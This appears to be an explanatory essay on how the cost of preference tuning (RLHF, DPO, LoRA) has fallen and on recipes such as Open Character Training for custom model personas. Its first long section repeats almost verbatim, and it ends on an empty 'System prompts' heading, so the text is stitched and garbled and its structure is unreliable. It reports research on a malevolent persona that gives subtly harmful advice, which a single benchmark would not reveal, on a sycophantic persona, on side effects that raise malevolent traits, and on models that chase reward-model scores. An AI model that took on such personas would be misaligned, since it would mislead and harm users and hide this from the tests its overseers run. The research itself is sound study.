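# Falling costs of preference tuning and the spread of custom model personas

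## What is preference tuning, and what made it expensive?

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Preference tuning is part of post-training, which covers all the training after a model has learned to predict text. It also gives an assistant much of its persona, meaning the stable manner, values and opinions it shows across conversations. For example, an assistant has a curt persona if it is short with everybody, not just with one rude user.

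In 2022, preference tuning required a hired workforce and a large model of one's own. Some of those costs have since fallen a great deal, and people well outside the big laboratories can now give a model a character of their choosing. Other costs have fallen much less, and the difference depends on what the money paid for.

### From text predictor to assistant

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a lot but is still bad at answering questions, because it was trained to continue documents rather than reply to people. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George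 W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Part of that change comes from instruction tuning. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now requests paired with good replies. By imitating these replies one token at a time, the model learns to answer requests.

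Preference tuning trains a model on whole answers, using bad examples as well as good ones. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, but the second reply is warmer. A computer can check arithmetic against the right result, but there is no right result for warmth, so somebody has to choose between the replies. The chosen reply doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one. Many thousands of these choices together produce a persona.

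Whoever runs an assistant can also set its manner without training, by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally don't see. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that tells a chatbot to be friendly and to talk like a pirate. The chatbot talks that way only while the instruction is in place. Preference tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so the new manner remains without the instructions.

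### The classic procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 text predictor, into an assistant called InstructGPT. This method became standard, and most later methods are easiest to understand as simplified versions of it.

Contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. That model then produced several answers to each new prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

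People are too slow to sit inside a training loop that needs a verdict on every fresh answer, so the team trained a stand-in for them, the reward model. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

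The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. With equal scores, the chance is 50%.

Training compares these predictions with the contractors' actual choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B. In the second case, the training step raises B's score and lowers A's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

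Reinforcement learning then takes over. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human needs to label anything at this point. But the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors, and a model that chases its score hard enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a second quantity from the score:

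score to maximise = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The "old" probability is the one that the model gave to the same answer before reinforcement learning began. The more the new model favours an answer that the old one thought unlikely, the more it loses, and β sets how steep the charge is. (Their preferred version also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because preference tuning alone had made the model worse at several standard tests of reading and translation.)

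### What InstructGPT took

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The imitation stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000. Each ranking produced at least six pairs, so the 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 comparisons or more. Even with this preparation, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

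Tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the imitation stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine that does a million billion operations a second. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

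Preference tuning was expensive for anyone except a company that already had a giant model, a research team and a budget for contractors, though it was never expensive compared with pretraining. Having the model mattered as much as having the staff and money. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so outsiders could not preference-tune it. That obstacle is gone for anyone willing to use an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and change. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) used only open-weight models in its own experiments, partly because the owner of a closed model can update it halfway through a study.

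In the 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed the researchers' instructions about what "better" meant. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the researchers noted that a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which the users themselves may not want. Any model tuned this way, not just InstructGPT, copies somebody's preferences, and the person who pays for the comparisons largely decides whose.

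Practice has since changed. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then added a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some of the newest recipes train a group of specialist models and distil them into one. Many developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Language models also often replace people as judges, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that DPO datasets typically take their ratings from them. The large laboratories are a partial exception. Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though nobody outside knows what mixture they use.

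### Six costs of a persona

It is useful to split the bill for a custom persona into six parts, because they have not moved together.

| Cost | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Decisions about which answer is better | Once per round of training |
| Compute | Processor time for the training itself | Once per round of training |
| Expertise | People who can choose the data, run the training and notice when it has gone wrong | Mostly before the first good result |
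| Testing | Evidence that the persona holds and that nothing else broke | At every change to the model |
| Serving | Processor time to write replies | In every conversation |
| Reaching users | An app, a brand, advertising, a place where people already are | For as long as the assistant runs |

Judgments were the obvious expense. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and running for six weeks. The early batches are used largely for calibration, and the buyer may throw much of them away. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but sometimes it doesn't. Comparisons help most when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new generation of models can mean paying for new data. Annotation also takes time. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models,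 fewer than 20 annotators worked over roughly nine months, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair.

Compute looks cheap by comparison, at least for small models. In one experiment in *Balancing the Budget* (2025), an hour on a rented processor, at about $1.75, was enough to tune an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. The experiment used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is trained while the original model stays fixed. At the rates the paper cites for human annotation, labeling the same examples would have cost $5,000 to $10,000.

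That comparison makes the newcomer look a little too cheap, because it prices a single run by people who already knew what to run. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few training runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before it had its final recipe. Expertise can also mean knowledge of the subject. Lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions for the legal assistant CoCounsel, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. I don't expect the cost of that kind of labour to fall as fast as the cost of processor time.

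## What is preference tuning, and what made it expensive?

Preference tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is part of post-training, which is all the training after the model has learned to predict text. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Preference tuning also gives an assistant much of its persona, the manner, values and opinions that stay stable across conversations.

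In 2022, preference tuning required a hired workforce and a large model of one's own. Some of those costs have since fallen a great deal, and people well outside the big laboratories can now give a model a persona of their choosing. Other costs have fallen much less, depending on what the money paid for.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result, called a base model, has learned a lot but is still bad at answering questions, because it was trained to continue documents rather than reply to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor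 of Florida, an online gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama base model, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Part of that change comes from instruction tuning. The model still predicts text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies. The model learns to answer requests by imitating these replies one token at a time.

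Preference tuning works on whole answers, and it gives the model bad examples as well as good ones. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. The advice is nearly the same, and the main difference is warmth. A computer can check arithmetic against the right result, but there is no right result for warmth, so somebody has to choose the better reply. The chosen reply doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one. Many thousands of these choices together produce a persona.

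Whoever runs an assistant can also set its manner without training, by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally don't see. In Lambert's example, the prompt instructs a chatbot to be friendly and talk like a pirate. The chatbot keeps this manner only while the instruction is in place. Preference tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, so the new manner remains even without instructions.

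### The classic procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its 2020 text predictor, into an assistant called InstructGPT. This method became standard, and many later ones are easiest to understand as simplifications of it.

Contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several answers to each prompt in a new batch, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of a preferred answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

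People are too slow to sit inside a training loop that needs a verdict on every fresh answer, so the team trained a stand-in for them, the reward model. This is a language model with a new last layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

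The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. With equal scores, the chance is 50%.

Training compares these predictions with what the contractors chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the contractor picked A, the penalty in the example is 0.31. If the contractor picked B, it is 1.31, and the training step pushes B's score up and A's down. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

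Reinforcement learning then takes over. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human needs to label anything at this point. But the reward model is only an imitation of the contractors, and a model that chases its score hard enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a second quantity from the score:

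score to maximise = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The "old" probability is the one that the model gave to the same answer before reinforcement learning began. The more the new model favours an answer that the old one rated unlikely, the more it loses, and β sets how steep the charge is. (Their preferred version also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because preference tuning alone had made the model worse at several standard tests of reading and translation.)

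### What InstructGPT took

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test, and the researchers wrote detailed instructions for those who passed and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The imitation stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and reinforcement learning 31,000. Each ranking contained at least six pairs, so the 33,000 prompts gave roughly 200,000 comparisons or more. Even with this screening and guidance, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

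Tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine that does a million billion operations a second. The imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

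Preference tuning was never expensive compared with pretraining, but it was expensive for anyone who didn't already have a giant model, a research team and a budget for contractors. Having the model mattered as much as the rest. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so outsiders could not tune it this way. That obstacle is gone for anyone content with an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and change. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used only open-weight models in their experiments for *Human or Synthetic?*, partly because the owner of a closed model can update it halfway through a study.

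The 2022 paper also describes whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed the researchers' written instructions on what "better" meant. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which the users themselves may not want. Any procedure of this kind copies some group's preferences, and whoever pays for the comparisons largely chooses the group.

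Practice has changed since then. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, then added a short round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some of the newest recipes train a group of specialist models and distil them into one. Many developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The ratings now often come from language models instead of people, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is typical of the datasets used for DPO. Lambert reports, however, that the large laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders don't know what mixture they use.

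### Six costs of a persona

The bill for a custom persona has six parts, and they have not moved together.

| Cost | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Decisions about which answer is better | Once per round of training |
| Compute | Processor time for the training itself | Once per round of training |
| Expertise | People who can choose the data, run the training and notice when it has gone wrong | Mostly before the first good result |
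| Testing | Evidence that the persona holds and that nothing else broke | At every change to the model |
| Serving | Processor time to write replies | In every conversation |
| Reaching users | An app, a brand, advertising, a place where people already are | For as long as the assistant runs |

Human preference judgments were the obvious expense. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The early batches go largely toward calibration, and the buyer may discard much of them. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week, but sometimes it doesn't. The data also goes stale, because comparisons help most when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new generation of models can require buying new data. Collecting judgments also took time. *Skywork-Reward-V2*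 (2025), a project that built reward models, had fewer than 20 annotators, who worked over roughly nine months.

Compute seems to cost very little compared with human labeling, at least for small models. In one experiment in *Balancing the Budget* (2025), an hour on a rented processor, at about $1.75, was enough to tune an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples. The experiment used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original model stays fixed. Labeling the same 10,000 examples would have cost between $5,000 and $10,000 at the human annotation rates cited in the paper.

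That comparison somewhat understates the newcomer's cost, because it counts only a single run by people who already knew what to run. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few training runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before settling on its final recipe. Expertise can also mean knowledge of a subject. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) mentions the legal assistant CoCounsel, for which lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions. However, when a team publishes its recipe, anyone who copies it can skip most of the experiments and may get the expertise almost free, which is why expertise is the hardest of the six to place.

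Cheaper training does not by itself make testing cheaper. A persona is especially hard to test because small shifts in character barely change scores on the usual benchmarks, so someone has to talk to the model at length or build a dedicated test.

Unlike all of these one-off costs, the cost of serving a model grows with every conversation. According to Qian and colleagues, the owners of closed models typically charge business customers a fine-tuning fee that depends on how much data the customer trains on, and an inference fee that depends on how much people then use the result. If the one-off costs, including the fine-tuning fee, total F, and each of n conversations costs c to serve, the average conversation costs F/n + c.

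If F is $500,000, the one-off cost is 5 cents per conversation for an assistant that holds ten million conversations, but $50 for one that holds 10,000, which is more than most small projects could afford. If F falls to $500, the small operator's one-off cost also drops to 5 cents per conversation, while c stays the same for both. A fall in one-off costs therefore matters most to operators with few users, though it doesn't bring them more users.

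That thousandfold drop is only an illustration, and the saving on judgments is smaller, though still large. Banerjee and colleagues price a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and a machine-made one at one or two cents, roughly 65 to 130 times cheaper. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that, since no single model could suit everyone, developers might one day offer models that different groups could easily tune or prompt to fit their own values. They warned that such models might still affect the rest of society. What happens when judgments, compute and perhaps expertise cost next to nothing, but testing, serving and reaching users remain costly?

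## How can a model be retrained with preferences that another model writes?

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found ways to do preference tuning without a reward model, to train only a small fraction of the weights, and to have a language model supply the preference judgments. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) combined these methods in a public recipe for training a model to have a persona described in about ten sentences.

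### Training on the pairs directly

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used algebra to derive DPO, a method for pursuing the goal of the InstructGPT procedure with only the preference pairs.

The classic procedure maximises the score r minus a charge for moving away from the old model. This problem has an exact solution. For every possible answer to a prompt,

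new probability = old probability × e^(r / β) / Z

The ideal model keeps the old model's probabilities but tilts them toward high-scoring answers, and the tilt is sharper when β is small. Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Computing it means adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly give, so the formula is of little practical use in this direction. It also works backwards, though. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

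r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The gap then depends only on probabilities that the new and old language models can compute directly, and there is nothing left for a reward model to do. DPO puts this gap into the same penalty that trains a reward model:

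loss = −log σ( β × log(new P(preferred) / old P(preferred)) − β × log(new P(rejected) / old P(rejected)) )

The first logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The factor β scales both changes, and σ and the outer logarithm work as they did for the reward model.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes each token of a 200-token preferred answer 5% more likely while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The small gains multiply, so the whole preferred answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The gap is then 0.98 and the loss is 0.32.

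Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently gets wrong. In the example, the weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the same gap favored the rejected answer, the weight would be 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO also saves computing because it trains on a fixed file of pairs, so the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. Developers still use it on much larger models. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred open-weight models, was aligned using DPO together with a form of reinforcement learning, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

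DPO has weaknesses that matter to anyone who wants to run it cheaply. Repeated passes over the same pairs can move the model steadily further from its starting point and overfit it to the data (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Proximal Preference Optimization*). DPO also works badly when the two answers are nearly alike. The loss depends only on the gap, so training can reduce it by lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Pang and colleagues trained models on sets of 5,000 pairs and got better results from pairs with a large difference in rating than from pairs with a small one. About half the pairs in the two popular datasets they examined differed by less than one point.

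### A small adapter in place of the whole model

DPO can still mean changing billions of weights. The adapters that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* avoid this.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are tables of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to the original, measuring, for example, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096. The product is a full-sized table of changes, but the two thin matrices together contain only 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288 weights, one thirty-second as many as the original.

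The 64 here is the rank, which can be smaller. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) used rank 8, which would take 65,536 new weights for the example matrix. A lower rank restricts the changes more, because every column in the table of changes must be a mixture of the same few columns. This seems to matter very little for a persona. In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained adapters that raise or lower personality traits such as extraversion, and the effect remained strong even at rank 1, which would take 8,192 new weights for the example matrix.

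LoRA saves less memory than these ratios suggest. The usual training algorithm stores two running averages for every weight it trains, so with LoRA it needs them only for the adapter. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 but the memory by a factor of only three. The frozen model still has to stay in memory, and every token still has to pass through it. The frozen model can also be compressed. For DPO, the code behind *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) stores it at 4 bits per weight.

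LoRA suits DPO, which has to compare the new model with the old one. Switching the adapter off gives back the old model, so the developer doesn't need a second copy. After training, the developer can add the adapter into the original matrices, and the resulting model runs as fast as the original.

### Judgments from a written description

DPO and LoRA still need the contractors, because somebody has to say which answer is better. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI gave much of this work to a language model. People wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and the model used it to choose the better answer in each pair. Later documents of this kind read more like a character description. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* contrasts the 2022 list with the "soul document" that came to light in late 2025, which explains who Claude should be and why. Anthropic confirmed that it had trained models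 on that document.

The large companies kept the details of their methods private. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training*, complained in his newsletter Interconnects that this kind of work had no clean public recipes or evaluations.

His team's recipe removes the comparison step that Constitutional AI gives to a model. One model answers a request while playing the persona, and another answers the same request without it. The in-character answer counts as the preferred one by definition. The two answers also tend to differ obviously, which DPO needs.

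### Open Character Training, step by step

Maiya and colleagues wrote 11 constitutions by hand, one for each persona. Each has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona. Seven personas are mainly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, mathematical and poetic. A loving persona offers gentle support, and a "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The sycophantic persona always agrees, praises the user excessively and excuses their mistakes. The malevolent one, which the paper calls misaligned, gives advice that looks helpful but steers the user toward harm.

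The team trained each persona into three open-weight models that their makers had already instruction-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The team first collected requests that would bring out the persona. For each statement in a constitution, they wrote a few requests by hand, and a larger Llama model produced many more like them. The team also added an existing set of general-purpose requests.

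A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then acted as the teacher. Its system prompt contained the constitution and told it to embody these traits without ever mentioning them. GLM 4.5 Air reasons before it answers, so the team also wrote the first sentence of its reasoning, which was about matching the reply to its traits. The teacher's replies became the preferred answers. The student, the model to be trained, answered the same requests with no special instructions, and its replies became the rejected answers.

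The team then trained the student with DPO, using rank-64 adapters, a β of 0.1 and about six million tokens of data per persona. The training data left out the teacher's system prompt, so the student learned to answer in character without being told to. The team also added a penalty for drifting from the original model and a loss term that trains the student to imitate the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues mention such imitation terms as a remedy when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall.

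In the last stage, called introspection in the paper, the student wrote its own training material. It answered each of ten requests for self-description 1,000 times. One request was for a letter to an earlier version of itself, and another was for a long encyclopedia-style biography, in which the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one of these, two sarcastic models discussed watching paint dry in extreme detail. Ordinary imitation training on the resulting 12,000 transcripts, about eight million tokens, produced a second adapter, which the team merged with the first.

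The idea behind this stage is that a model in character will fill in details that ten sentences leave out. Maiya and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly why the stage helps.

No one marked one answer as better than another. The human work consisted of writing the constitution and some sample requests, and revising the wording after testing early versions. The team published its code, data and adapters but restricted access to the risky personas.

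### How well the personas held

Models are unreliable when they describe their own personalities, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model chose to adopt. A system prompt offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary request, and GLM 4.5 Air guessed which trait the model had picked. After 25,000 of these comparisons, the team could rank all the traits with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess.

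The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Training on a short text had made three companies' assistants much more alike. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitution only described what was wanted. Some of the agreement may come from GLM 4.5 Air, because all three models had imitated its answers and it was also the judge.

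The team then compared trained personas with two cheaper methods: a system prompt containing the constitution, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. It added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY", in eight different wordings, to 500 requests. A small classifier, trained to recognise the 11 personas, then predicted the persona behind each reply. Prompted models often fell back into the tone of a generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training had the best average score across Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

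In a harder test, the original model gave the first reply in its usual neutral voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, for this second reply. It also shows how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

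| Model | F1 after DPO only | F1 after full training | Coherence wins against prompting | Coherence wins against steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

The self-written transcripts clearly made the personas more stable. The advantage in coherence is also large, except when Gemma is compared with prompting, where the 57% result is within the margin of error of a tie. But the judge was again the model that had written the preferred answers. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend checking the results with human raters and other judges.

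*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) provides a partial check of the published Qwen adapters by having a mixed group of models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge one another's answers to moral dilemmas against each constitution. On average, a persona gained 156 Elo points on its own constitution. The sycophancy persona gained the most, at 241, and the flourishing persona gained the least, at 15, probably because Qwen's makers had already trained the model to be helpful and harmless.

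In the same experiment, a system prompt was highly effective for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, so a customer who only wants a humorous persona may not need to train a model. For the mathematical persona, however, the prompt lowered the score by 26 points, while training raised it by 223.

Training did not always make a persona hard to remove. A loving system prompt undid most of the malevolent persona, but none of the tested prompts changed the loving persona much.

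### General ability and side effects

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that only the malevolent one had lost ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 67% to 65% with the loving persona and 64% with the flourishing one, both within the margin of error, but to 54% with the malevolent one. That larger drop may be intentional, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice and many of its training answers were subtly wrong.

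The conclusion is slightly too favorable to the benign personas. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen fell from about 55% to 48% with the flourishing persona and 47% with the loving one, drops several times the standard error. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the same two personas raised Qwen's score from about 60% to 70%. The malevolent Qwen scored 73.5% on MMLU, against 74.1% for the original, so someone who ran only MMLU would have had no reason to suspect that the model was malevolent.

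Training a model on one persona can also strengthen other traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* reports that a Qwen model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the malevolent constitution, while the model trained on that constitution gained 115. Prompting the model to be sarcastic had no such effect. The paper warns that its scoring method may be less reliable for malevolent constitutions, because the method assumes that models which follow a constitution well are also good judges of it.

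Even a persona meant to do nothing has some effect. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter with a constitution containing instructions not to vary on any of the five traits they were studying. They measured how often Llama wrongly apologised when a user pushed back on a correct answer. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

### Larger models

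*Open Character Training* used only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because the team lacked the compute for larger ones. A commenter on *A list of research directions in character training*, a 2026 forum post, doubted that results from models of that size would extend to frontier models. Several people have since tried variants of the method, though not always on bigger models. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a hobbyist's report of 47 training runs with five new personas, also used Llama 3.1 8B but changed the order of the stages. Adversarial prompts broke the character 35% of the time after training, down from 65%, and reasoning quality fell slightly.

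Another hobbyist, mo, trained the sycophantic persona into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and described the results in a blog post named after the paper, *Open Character Training*. The smaller model agreed with a user who claimed that the Earth is flat. The larger one lavishly praised the user's curiosity but maintained that the Earth is an oblate spheroid. Its trait ranking also changed less, with a correlation of 0.70 between the rankings before and after training, compared with 0.42 for the smaller model.

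This is encouraging if it holds, since flattery does less damage when the facts remain accurate. But the experiment covered only one persona, with 2,000 trait contests per model instead of 25,000 and a small model as judge. mo suggests that the larger model's existing identity makes it harder to change, but a larger model may also need more training.

The same post describes an attempt to bring back the reward model. The reward model was trained on the teacher's and student's answers, and it mostly learned to tell their styles apart. Reinforcement learning with it then produced an assistant that gave short, repetitive replies. DPO was simpler and worked better for this kind of data.

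Baines and colleagues ran a modified recipe on models of up to 32 billion parameters, though they skipped some of the more expensive evaluations on the larger ones. They had the teacher write the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, which gave a cleaner contrast. Replacing GLM 4.5 Air with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher made essentially no difference, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one company's model.

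Retraining may not need a stronger teacher. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model and no preference pairs. One copy, the student, wrote an answer. The other, which was frozen and had the constitution in its system prompt, computed how likely it would have been to write each token. Training moved the student toward those probabilities. The persona was an agent that dislikes financial risk to a mathematically defined degree.

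Dhoot and colleagues tried this on two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion. All four could play the persona when the constitution was in the system prompt. On the main test, training brought both Gemma models close to that level without the prompt, while both Qwen models improved much less. Model family therefore mattered more than size. The amount of training also mattered, since the Gemma models barely changed over the first two million tokens and then improved sharply.

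Constitutions written as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules about what to do in a given situation, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Scores on a revised version of MMLU stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. However, all four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was unintended. The largest Gemma learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be, and it turned down favourable gambles on every question that tested the exact degree of caution.

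## How can behaviour be changed with no training at all?

An operator can change a model's persona without changing its weights. Written instructions and stored examples work through an API, the interface through which companies sell other software access to a closed model. Activation steering requires access to the weights. None of these methods needs a training run, but some make every conversation more expensive.

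### System prompts

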